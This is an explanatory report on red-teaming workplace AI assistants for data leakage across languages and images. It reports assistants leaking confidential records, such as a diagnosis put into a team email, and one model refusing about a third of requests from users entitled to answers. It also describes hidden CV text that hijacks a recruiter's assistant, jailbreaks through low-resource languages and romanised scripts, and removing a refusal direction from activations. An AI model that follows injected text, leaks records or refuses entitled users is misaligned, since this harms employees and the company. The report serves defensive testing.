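# Red teaming workplace AI assistants for data leakage through other languages and images

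## What a company assistant can leak, and to whom

A workplace AI assistant is a language model that a company has connected to its own documents, customer records and software, so that staff can ask it questions in everyday language and give it small jobs such as drafting an email. For example, Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot can reach a company's mailboxes and its files in SharePoint and OneDrive. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, *Fortune*, 2026) cites Microsoft data showing that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use AI agents, which are assistants that take actions as well as answer questions.

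An assistant leaks when it discloses protected information to someone not entitled to it, in an answer or through an action such as sending an email. Companies look for leaks by red teaming, authorised testing in which people or programs act as attackers to find failures before real attackers do. Developers wrote and tested most safeguards in English, but staff write in many languages, and current models also accept photographs, scans and speech. Red teams therefore test whether a question in Swahili, or an instruction inside an image, gets past a safeguard that stops the same request typed in English. The result depends on the safeguard and on where the data is held.

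### From question to answer

A hypothetical company has a staff assistant that answers from personnel files. Dana, a warehouse supervisor, asks it how many days of leave her team member Tomas has left.

Software combines Dana's question with other text into one long prompt before the model receives it. The prompt begins with the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions, which users normally do not see. Here, these instructions identify the model as a staff assistant and forbid it to reveal confidential information. A search component then looks through the personnel files for passages relevant to Dana's question and adds what it finds to the prompt, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) describes the usual arrangement in companies, in which the system message,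 user's question and document excerpts follow one another in a single prompt, and the model continues the text with an answer.

Leave balances change, so the assistant may also need a tool, which is a program the model can call. One tool might query the payroll database and another might send email. Many assistants also have a memory, made up of notes from earlier conversations that the software adds to later prompts.

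Some companies use a model called an input judge to decide whether a user's request may go through, and an output filter to check the answer before the user sees it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, found this pair typical of studies that try to keep personal data, such as names, addresses and phone numbers, out of answers. The judge blocks requests that look like attempts at extraction, and the filter blanks out identifiers. The judge has to understand Dana's question to rule on it, while a filter can find a phone number by its pattern alone.

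### Where the data comes from

The system prompt can itself leak. A careless developer may have put a password in it, or the company's unpublished rules on redundancy pay. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, advised developers in its 2025 list to keep sensitive data out of the system prompt and not to rely on that prompt to control behaviour strictly, according to a summary by the security company Tripwire. SC Media reports that the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection (input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions) first and disclosure of sensitive information second. That edition also has a separate entry for "hidden context exposure".

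Retrieved documents hold far more. In the example they include contracts, sick notes and disciplinary letters, and the risk of a leak depends heavily on when the software checks who is asking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three options. A company can store access rights with every passage and filter during the search, which works until the rules become complicated or change often. It can keep separate collections that no search crosses, which gives the strongest isolation but is the most expensive to run. Or it can let the search return everything and remove the forbidden passages before the model sees them. This is the easiest option to build but the weakest, because the forbidden passages have already left the document store and only one filter keeps them from the model.

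An assistant that uses tools needs finer access checks than those on whole documents. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) splits the decision for assistants that query databases into whether the user may ask about this person, whether they may use this area of the business's data, and which fields the system should mask. Dana may look up Tomas and may see leave records, but not the bank account number in the next column. Memory needs similar care because if the assistant saves a note during a personnel officer's session and the software loads that note into Dana's session, the information reaches Dana without any search of the files.

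Training data is the hardest source to control after the fact. Companies sometimes fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own material. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), describes a model trained on pay policies that employees outside the personnel department are not allowed to read. Such an employee can question the model, on purpose or by accident, and it can reveal the substance of the policies in paraphrase. Because the employee never receives a document, there is none to check. The paper's rule is that only people with access to every document in the fine-tuning set may use the resulting model. Microsoft sells a product, Copilot Tuning, that is built on a version of this rule.

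### Who ends up with it

Suppose Dana, a legitimate user, asks the assistant what her manager earns, which she isn't authorized to know. She may ask plainly, or she may word the request to override the model's standing instructions. The second method is called direct prompt injection because the user types the attack herself. Either way, the data goes to Dana, and a check on what she is allowed to read would prevent the leak.

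An outsider has no account and has to work through someone else's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV. The recruiter's assistant reads the CV, treats the hidden text as an instruction and approves the candidate. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attack arrives in content that the system reads. If the same assistant had access to personnel files and an email tool, an attacker could use hidden text to try to make it send data out. Checking the recruiter's reading rights would not prevent this, because the recruiter is entitled to read everything the assistant fetched and the leak occurs when the data is sent. For this reason, Bhatt and colleagues want software to confirm that everyone involved in an exchange, including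 the recipient of a reply, may see whatever goes into it. They report that attacks through an incoming email can succeed even when a person reviews both that email and the assistant's draft.

Leaks often happen without an attacker. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to email the team that Tomas's shifts need cover next week. The assistant finds his leave record, which gives the reason for his absence, and includes the diagnosis in the email. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of failure in 125 simulated office tasks. In each task, the assistant normally came across four items that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not get. The nine models tested, all from 2024 and 2025, disclosed at least one forbidden item in 15.8% to 50.9% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also passed on only 53% of the items the recipient needed. GPT-5 passed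 on 93% and leaked in 28% of tasks. Messages to superiors leaked more than messages to subordinates. Because the tasks were simulated and scored by another model, which agreed with human labels 83–91% of the time, the exact rates matter less than the finding that ordinary requests were enough to cause leaks.

A less obvious leak comes from files that are shared too widely. Microsoft says that Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view, but warns in the same guidance that staff save business-critical files in places open to many colleagues. If a redundancy plan sits in a folder that the whole company can open, an employee may find it in an answer about her goals for the quarter. Before assistants, the effort of searching kept people from finding such files, but Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said that "agents don't get frustrated or tired". If a red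 team finds the plan by asking in Japanese, the cause is the folder's settings, and asking in English would have revealed it too.

### Permissions and instructions

To keep Dana from seeing salaries, an administrator can withhold the salary column from supervisors' accounts, or a developer can write in the system prompt that the assistant must not discuss pay with anyone outside the personnel department. If the administrator withholds the column, the model never has the figure and cannot disclose it in any language. If the company relies on the system prompt instead, the figure may be in the prompt, and whether the model discloses it depends on how it interprets the rule and Dana's question together.

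Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, built a strict form of the permission for an imaginary clinic. A gate made of ordinary software stands between the model and the document store. It checks the requester's role, the setting in which that role applies and their assigned patients against the document's subject, sensitivity and list of permitted roles. It never reads the request, so no phrasing can widen what comes back. The gate reproduced its policy on all 2,520 pairings of requester and document, which mainly confirms that the code works as intended.

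The team also had language models write the document labels that the gate relies on. The models judged sensitivity correctly for 78–86% of documents, but the worst configuration reproduced the list of permitted readers for only 23%. Repeating an identical request five times changed between 13 and 124 access decisions, depending on the configuration.

A model asked to apply written access rules when it answers can both leak data and refuse people who are entitled to it. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury et al., 2025) took English questions about databases, invented four staff roles with different rights, and put those rights in the prompt. On the set of questions closer to real business data, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, refused 76% of the questions it should have refused. About a third of its refusals went to people entitled to an answer. When a second model checked each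 database query against the policy, the 76% rose to 95%. Models have improved a great deal since then, but these errors occurred in a test that used only English.

Most safeguards around an assistant work like instructions rather than permissions. An input judge, for example, is a model that reads requests and can misread them. Bhatt and colleagues class input cleaning, output filtering and protective training as measures that make a leak less likely but do not rule it out. Permissions can also fail, because they enforce whatever someone has set, even if that leaves a folder open to everyone. But a wrong setting exposes the same files whatever language the request is in. Changing the language, or moving from text to an image, can affect whether data leaks only where protection depends on the model's understanding.

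### Tokens, safety training and refusal

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It computes how likely each possible next token is given the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The model receives the system prompt, Dana's question and Tomas's leave record as one sequence. Models that accept images turn them into numbers that they process alongside the text. As David C explains, nothing in this process separates instructions from data. Developers can mark where a document begins and train the model to prioritize the system prompt, but the model learns that priority as a tendency and can depart from it.

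Refusal is also a learned tendency. A model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. Developers then add safety training, in which they show the model requests with suitable responses, including refusals, and adjust it towards the answers that human raters or another model prefer. The model then becomes likely to refuse requests that resemble the ones it learned to refuse. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that most of these methods were designed for English and need large sets of labelled examples, which do not exist for most of the world's languages.

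The imbalance between languages begins with the raw text. In August 2026, 49.5% of websites were in English and 6.0% were in Spanish, the next most common language, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). English can dominate even a deliberately multilingual project. *MrBERT* (2026) describes a model for analysing text in many European languages. English made up 4.12 trillion of its 6.11 trillion training tokens, or about 6,500 English tokens for every Irish one. Languages with little text available for training, such as Khmer or Swahili, are called low-resource languages. The gaps between non-English languages can also be large. *TokEval* (2026) used a training mix with 266 times as much Russian as Tamil in its experiments, to imitate the differences in most real collections.

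Safety data leans further towards English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only. A model may therefore converse well in a language in which it has had little refusal training or testing.

### Harmful content and leaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Jailbreak testers usually ask for something that is dangerous no matter who receives it, such as instructions for building a weapon, so a grader can mark the answer without knowing who asked.

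Whether disclosing a salary is a leak depends on who receives it. The payroll clerk needs to know Tomas's salary, and Tomas may see it too, but showing it to a colleague is a leak. Researchers often describe the difference with contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, which judges privacy by whether a flow of information suits its context. The theory describes each flow by the person the data concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the conditions of the transfer. In the salary example, only the recipient changes. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) treats sharing as appropriate only if the recipient's role is legitimate and the present context calls for the information. For example, a personnel officer may read a sick note when arranging cover, but not when planning the office party.

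Training a model to recognise dangerous topics does little to prevent these leaks, because a salary figure is not a dangerous topic. Pattern-matching tools can detect a card number, but, as Bhatt and colleagues point out, they cannot determine whether an answer draws on material the reader isn't allowed to see.

A poor score on jailbreaks in some language is therefore weak evidence about leaks in it. A model that answers weapons questions in Swahili will leak nothing from the personnel files if its search returns only what the user is allowed to see. Another may refuse every weapons question in every language and still email Tomas's diagnosis to the whole team, in English. Leaking also takes some competence, since the assistant has to find the right record and follow the request. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work in which models followed instructions less reliably, as well as less safely,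 in languages with less training text. In those languages, weaker refusals would tend to increase leaks, while weaker comprehension would tend to reduce them.

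## How red teams test for leaks across languages and input types

Only testing can show which of these two effects is stronger in a given assistant. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) lists the usual steps: choosing what to test, assembling a team, working out who might attack and how, running the tests, reporting, fixing and retesting. The most detailed public advice on leaks is in the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published work on measuring attacks that succeed only some of the time.

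### Setting up the test

Before testing begins, the company authorises the test, names the systems that testers may access and forbids certain methods. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a Singapore exercise in January 2026 whose rules banned brute-force guessing and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system. Testers must also avoid causing a real leak while looking for one. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in nine languages with simulated tools, so an agent that tried to email a password to a stranger did not actually send it.

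The team then decides who the attacker is and what that person may see. To imitate Dana, the warehouse supervisor, testers need an account with a supervisor's rights. If they log in as an administrator, they are entitled to everything the assistant shows them and cannot find a leak. When they imitate an outsider, they can only send in a document or an email. The team also decides whether the attacker knows the system prompt and how many tries the attacker gets before someone notices.

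OWASP suggests that internal applications might be less risky than public ones. IMDA ranks leakage as a lesser concern for an internal medical chatbot but still recommends a small test. That ranking is doubtful for an assistant built on personnel files, because the people most curious about an employee's salary are other employees.

Next, the team plants secrets, which are made-up strings or records that let testers recognise a leak with certainty. The Starter Kit calls them canary phrases, and in competitions they are known as flags. In Dana's company, testers could add an invented employee and salary to the personnel files, one made-up code to the system prompt and another to the notes saved from a colleague's session. If a code turns up in an answer, the testers know where it came from and that the model didn't guess it. They can't be certain with an ordinary home address, because models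 invent plausible ones. IMDA therefore separately counts cases where an assistant agrees to disclose something but gets it wrong. It also advises using canary phrases sparingly, since they can change how the assistant behaves.

After finding a leak this way, testers still need to find its cause. OWASP advises teams to examine the model, its guardrails, the surrounding software and how people use the system. IMDA starts with the complete application and then tests the parts, for example by comparing leaks with and without the system prompt. If testers run the document search directly with Dana's access rights and it returns the redundancy plan, the permissions are wrong and the language of her question did not cause the leak.

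### Matching the versions

To learn whether language or input type matters, testers give the assistant the same task in several versions and hold everything else constant. For example, *Beyond Words* (Derner and Batistič, 2025) used the same prompts in seven languages and four input forms.

Machine translation is the cheapest way to produce each language version of a request, and it keeps the versions close in meaning, but it also produces sentences that office workers wouldn't write. Native speakers can write more natural requests, but requests written independently in Malay and English will differ in more than language. In the Singapore exercise, organisers machine-translated the tasks and partner institutes reviewed them, while the testers wrote their own attacks. The Singaporean testers found colloquial Malay more effective than formal Malay translated from English. This was the participants'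 observation rather than a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a translated test can underestimate leaks. A team that can afford both would use translated requests to compare languages and requests written by native speakers to look for failures. IMDA recommends rewriting test prompts in each language's conversational style and having native speakers or language experts review the answers.

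Staff also switch languages mid-sentence, and many Hindi speakers type Hindi in Latin letters. Romanised Hindi has no single standard spelling, and the model splits it into different tokens from the same words in Devanagari, the usual script. A safeguard that works on textbook Hindi may therefore fail on what staff type, or block it needlessly. The Starter Kit lists other languages and mixtures of languages among the techniques a test should cover. In one of its case studies, testers tried to extract product specifications and hidden instructions from a manufacturer's internal chatbot, and found that guardrails could work in English but fail in Chinese. They advised the company to test every language the chatbot supports.

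Testers also have to decide whether to translate the system prompt. If a company uses a single English system prompt for staff who write in a dozen languages, the team should translate only the question. If the company has a separate Khmer version, the test should use Khmer instructions too. When the all-Khmer version leaks, the model may be following Khmer rules less reliably, or it may be failing to recognise a forbidden request in Khmer. Testers can separate these explanations by asking the Khmer question under both the English and the Khmer system prompts. The language of the documents also matters, because an assistant that answers in Khmer from an English file has to translate the record before it can leak it.

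Translating tools is harder still. Seah and colleagues translated parts of the tools' code, such as descriptions and realistic names, along with the tasks. Sometimes a tool failed because a translator had changed a name in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up. Testers need to mark such runs as technical failures, not as evidence of safety.

Published guidance covers images and sound in less depth. OWASP notes that the choice of techniques depends on the kinds of input and output the model handles. IMDA limits the Starter Kit to text applications and leaves multimodal ones, which also handle images or audio, to later versions. However, one of its case studies, a test of a fact-checking service on WhatsApp, included instructions in images. NIST's draft framework of August 2026 gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own tests and is meant to extend to multimodal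 systems and agents, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

The natural comparison for an image test is the same wording typed as text. The team also has to ask a harmless question about the image's contents to check that the model can read it. If it can't, the team learns nothing about the safeguards from a failed attack.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose the planted secret is a redundancy plan with the code name Kingfisher. The simplest scoring program searches every answer for that exact word. It will miss a Spanish answer that calls the plan *Martín pescador*, a Russian answer that spells Kingfisher in Cyrillic letters and an English answer that describes the plan without naming it. A search for a salary of 42,000 would also miss a Japanese answer that writes it as 4万2000. Translation and changes of script make these misses more likely outside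 English, so exact matching can hide the difference in leakage between languages that the test is meant to measure. A random code is easier to match because it has no translation, but the assistant may treat it differently from a salary.

Testers use a scoring model to label results as safe or unsafe, and it can recognise a paraphrase. IMDA recommends fixed rules for well-defined formats such as phone numbers, a scoring model where the answer needs interpretation, and people for specialist or high-stakes cases. Scoring models also make errors. In the test by Seah and colleagues, they disagreed with human graders most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili.

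Human graders also differ. In that test, some forced doubtful cases into pass or fail, while others were more likely to mark them as impossible to assess. Because each language needs graders who speak it, a difference between graders can look like a difference between languages. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends using the same criteria and graders throughout and checking automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. The paper covers ordinary automated tests and leaves red teaming out of scope, but comparisons of leaks between languages need the same precautions.

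Testers also need to include harmless requests that the assistant should answer, such as Dana's about Tomas's leave balance, and count how many it wrongly refuses. An assistant that refused every question in Khmer would never leak data in Khmer, but it would be useless to anyone asking in Khmer. IMDA suggests a small set of realistic requests, including some for sensitive information that the user needs and is allowed to see. These requests also show whether the assistant understands the language. If it can't find a leave balance when Dana asks in Lao, the absence of leaks in Lao is weak evidence that its safeguards work.

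Teams should report leaks and refusals of harmless tasks separately. Seah and colleagues used a single pass rate, in which an agent failed if it either leaked data or refused a harmless task. That is a reasonable measure of an agent's overall behavior, but one language can score lower than another because the agent refused more harmless tasks, even if it leaked no more data.

### Repeated attempts

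Models usually choose each token with an element of chance, so the same question may get a refusal the first time and a salary the second. If each attempt leaks with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all *n* attempts pass without a leak with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 2% chance of leaking data, 50 attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one leak, and 100 attempts give about 87%. A refusal on the first try therefore doesn't show that the assistant is safe from an attacker who can try many times.

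The same formula shows how little a clean result proves. If the true rate were 3%, 100 attempts would still produce no leaks almost 5% of the time, so 100 clean attempts rule out only rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. Ten clean attempts rule out only rates above about 26%. IMDA suggests 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic. If a team tries 50 prompts once each and finds no leaks, the true rate could still be nearly 6%.

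Rare failures need far larger tests. By the formula, detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 given in the Starter Kit. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of triggering the failure at least once is only 63%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't always true. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test in which staff at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation hid instructions for five malicious tasks in data that an agent would read. The agent ran on a Claude model from October 2024. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time when the staff tried each once, and 80% when they tried each 25 times. With a 57% success rate per attempt, the formula would predict almost 100% after 25 attempts. The prediction is too high because some attacks nearly always work and others hardly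 ever do. For example, if half the attacks always succeeded and the rest never did, the average would stay at 50% however many times each was tried.

Testers should therefore apply the formula to each task, not to an average across tasks. They should also start every attempt in a new conversation with memory cleared, because an earlier refusal can affect the next answer. For the overall result, NIST has proposed statistical models that can account for differences in difficulty between test items, and has illustrated them on three benchmarks, one of them multilingual.

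An attack success rate can be the share of attempts, prompts or documents for which an attack worked, and these shares can differ widely. If a team tries 20 tasks 50 times each and sees 20 leaks, the rate per attempt is 2%. The share of tasks that leaked could be anywhere from 5%, if all the leaks came from one task, to 100%, if each task leaked once. IMDA reports the Singapore results per attempt, but also says that every tester extracted at least one secret. In another competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and NIST reports at least one success against every model. If leaking the payroll even once would do serious harm, the company should care most about the chance of at least one leak in as many attempts as an attacker could realistically make.

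To compare languages, testers need an English baseline with the same number of attempts. If an assistant leaks 2% of the time in both English and Swahili, a tester who tries ten times in English and 50 times in Swahili has an 18% chance of seeing a leak in English and a 64% chance in Swahili. Slightly more than half the time, the tester will find a leak only in Swahili, and may report a language gap that doesn't exist. People are prone to this mistake because they try harder in languages where they expect to find leaks.

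Small gaps between languages can be noise, even when each language is tested with the same number of tasks. Seah and colleagues ran 156 tasks per language once on each model, and point out that a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks. With a sample of that size, a rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of roughly eight points either way. Matched tasks help because testers can repeat the ones that leaked in Swahili but not in English.

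### Repair and retest

After a fix, the team should rerun the whole test in every language, including the harmless requests. IMDA warns that a change to the system prompt can fix one failure and cause another. For instance, a new rule that stops salary leaks in Khmer might make the assistant refuse to give Dana a leave balance in English. IMDA also recommends retesting after changes to the model, the system prompt or the connected software. Teams should set the pass mark before testing and document any later change to it.

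A retest needs new attacks as well as old ones. When NIST's staff and British colleagues developed new attacks for the same Claude model, the success rate in a simulated office rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. They developed the attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the rise did not come from tuning to particular tasks. For a multilingual assistant, this means asking native speakers to write new attacks after each repair, because the repaired safeguard may block only the old wording.

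Testers also have to keep the number of attempts high. If a repair did nothing and the flaw still leaks 2% of the time, 20 attempts will produce no leak about two times in three.

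## Why refusals learned mainly in English weaken in other languages

In most published tests that compare languages, researchers ask a model for harmful content and count how often it refuses. Small models refuse far less often in low-resource languages than in English. The stronger commercial models in these tests show smaller gaps on plain requests, although some jailbreaks widen them. Researchers who have looked inside small models for the cause disagree about it.

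### Refusal rates by language

Yong and colleagues (2023) translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages and got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time. Translating into high-resource languages worked less than 15% of the time, according to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues. Around the same time, Deng and colleagues found that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. OpenAI has since replaced the models in both tests several times.

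Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six later models in ten languages. They sent harmful requests from two standard collections, HarmBench (200 requests) and AdvBench (520), first as plain questions and then inside two published jailbreaks. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that got an unsafe answer, both when sent as plain questions and when sent with a jailbreak that adds text meant to discourage refusal.

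| Model | English, plain | Bengali, plain | Telugu, plain | English, jailbreak | Bengali, jailbreak | Telugu, jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 99.0 | 85.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 94.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 15.5 | 35.5 | 99.5 | 88.0 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 38.0 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 87.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 82.0 | 38.5 |
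| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 16.0 |

On plain requests, all four open models (those anyone can download) gave many more unsafe answers in Bengali and Telugu than in English. GPT-4o's gap between English and Bengali was eight answers in 200, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse in English.

With the jailbreak, the three smallest models gave unsafe answers to almost every English request but to fewer Telugu ones. Atil and colleagues suggest that a model has to be good at a language to follow a complicated attack written in it, and they conclude that high-resource languages are more vulnerable to jailbreaks. But this jailbreak worked better in Bengali and Telugu than in English on Llama 3.1 70B and the two commercial models. Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in English but gave them to 47.5% of the Swahili requests. Perhaps developers had already trained these models against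 known attacks, mainly in English. The team's other jailbreak, which restates the request in formal logic, worked about equally well on GPT-4o in English (61%) and Swahili (62%).

Translation alone has become a weak attack on commercial models. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven of them from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They sent 47 harmful requests one at a time in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, with English for comparison. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model did best in English, but the differences between languages across all the models were not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

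Conversations that approach the harmful request over several turns worked much better. The researchers machine-translated 55 of these from English. On average, the models gave harmful answers in 73% of the conversations in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in isiZulu and 46% in isiXhosa. English had an advantage because the conversations came from a collection of attacks that had already succeeded in English. The models also gave more garbled or irrelevant replies in isiXhosa and isiZulu.

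Native speakers then corrected the opening messages and carried on the conversations. Attack success rose by about 12 points in isiXhosa and 13 in isiZulu, and Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation had made the attacks less effective. However, success also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation. Better translation may therefore account for only part of the gain, since people can also adapt to a model's replies in ways a fixed script can't. The samples were also small, with about ten conversations per model in Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu.

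*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on 385 AdvBench requests translated into 18 languages. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of requests in the group of languages with the most training text, which included English and Spanish, and nearly 80% in the group with the least, which included Yoruba and Guaraní. The way a language was written also mattered. In Hindi, the same model failed to refuse 15% of requests in Devanagari and 99% in Latin letters. Mixing languages within a sentence weakened refusals across the whole range of languages.

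These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Ifebi and colleagues counted every answer that was not a refusal, after discarding those that were very short or in the wrong language, so fluent nonsense counted as a successful attack. Atil and colleagues counted only unsafe answers and left out invalid ones. Both teams tested Qwen2.5 7B with AdvBench requests in Swahili, and the failure rate was 96% by the first measure and 36% by the second. The translations and scoring models also differed, but much of the gap probably comes from answers that were not refusals but were useless to an attacker. The second measure is better suited to data leakage, since a garbled reply to a question about someone's salary discloses nothing.

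### When poor fluency looks like safety

A model can also appear safe in a language because it writes that language badly. In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) rewrote 300 harmful questions using six persuasion techniques, such as appealing to an authority, and translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Averaged over five open models, the attacks succeeded on 72% of prompts in Hindi, 66% in English and 59% in Punjabi. If refusal training alone determined these rates, we would expect English to have the lowest.

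The team suspected that the models' Punjabi answers were too short or incoherent to count as harmful. To test this, they added an instruction to answer in English. Successful attacks using Punjabi prompts about illegal activity rose from 124 of 180 (68.89%) to 148 (82.22%). This fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only one language and one category of request. Part of the rise may also come from the scoring model, if it detects harmful detail more easily in English.

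Poor fluency doesn't explain every low attack success rate. One of the five models, Llama-3-Nanda-10B, learned mainly from Hindi and English. Attacks succeeded on 68% of its Hindi prompts and 26% of its Bengali ones, but it explicitly refused 15% of the Hindi prompts and 60% of the Bengali ones. Because all the prompts were harmful, the test can't show whether the model recognised the harm in Bengali or refused what it didn't understand.

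A company that runs a multilingual assistant could see the same effect. If the assistant has to answer in English, for example so that managers can review its replies, it may give complete answers to questions it would have handled badly in Punjabi.

### Multilingual tests in system cards

Developers publish test results for new models in system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 describes tests of disallowed content in multiple languages. Some of the tests are long conversations, and other models grade the answers. The later card for GPT-5.6 keeps the harder set of tests, which is based on challenging examples from real use, because OpenAI found that its standard tests had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models scored too well to be told apart. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model gave harmless responses to a high share of single harmful requests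 and refused few harmless ones.

These models are much newer than those in the academic tests, and their overall results are better. But a model can score well overall and still do badly in one language. If 1% of the test prompts were in Swahili and a model answered half of those unsafely, its total score would fall by only half a percentage point. A company with Swahili-speaking staff needs the Swahili result by itself, along with the number of prompts it is based on.

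### Finding a refusal signal inside a model

A model passes text through a stack of layers, about 30 in the small models researchers usually study. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Researchers can record these activations and, in a model they have downloaded, change them as it runs.

To find a signal linked to refusal, they give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They record the activation at the last token of each request and average it within each set. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a direction, *v*, which they scale to length 1:

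*v* = (harmful average − harmless average) / length of that difference

They can then score any new request by how far its activation, *h*, points along the direction:

score = *h* · *v*

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Harmful requests should get higher scores than harmless ones.

A high score shows only that the direction correlates with harmful requests. To test whether it affects refusal, researchers change the direction and keep the request the same. They can remove it from the activation by subtracting (*h* · *v*)*v*, or add a chosen amount of it, λ*v*. Arditi and colleagues (2024) did this with English requests. Removing the direction made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Because nothing else changed, this is evidence that the direction causally affects refusal.

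Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 14 languages and found that a direction taken from English requests controlled refusal in the others almost perfectly. The models therefore seem to use much the same internal mechanism for refusal in every language covered by their safety training. This does not explain why harmful requests in Swahili or Yoruba so often fail to activate that mechanism.

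### Rival explanations

Wang and colleagues proposed that models separate harmful from harmless requests less cleanly in languages other than English. If a model captures little of a Guaraní sentence's meaning, its activations will contain little information about whether the request is dangerous, so a refusal mechanism will have little to act on.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) argues that the model usually has the information that a request is harmful but fails to act on it. The study tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages. Gemma refused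 the largest share of harmful requests in those languages, 70.3%, compared with 28.8% for Qwen.

The researchers computed a single direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all 23. They then measured the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, which would be 0.5 by guessing. Most languages were above 0.85, and even the weakest stayed far above 0.5, including where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests.

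But harmful requests in the low-resource languages scored lower overall. Suppose a model refuses anything scoring above 6, and harmful English requests average 9 while harmless ones average 2. If harmful Khmer requests average 5 and harmless ones 1, a researcher can still easily tell the two Khmer groups apart, but the model will answer most of the harmful requests.

Aziz and colleagues then removed the direction at a middle layer, which cut refusals of harmful requests in the high-resource languages to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. Adding the direction restored many of the missing refusals in low-resource languages, though it had to be added more strongly than in English or Spanish. This is the strongest causal evidence in the debate, but it shows only that the direction influences refusal in these models. It doesn't show that the model had recognised the Khmer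 request as harmful, since Arditi and colleagues could make models refuse harmless requests in the same way. The evidence for recognition comes from the scores and is correlational. A researcher can measure the difference in the activations, but the model may not be using it.

The team also built a classifier that reads the activations and decides whether to add the direction or remove it. They adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. Across the three models, it raised the average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures occurred because the classifier mistook a harmful request for a harmless one. In Qwen, 68% occurred after the classifier had judged correctly and added the direction but the model still answered, so a weak signal can't be the whole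 explanation for Qwen's failures.

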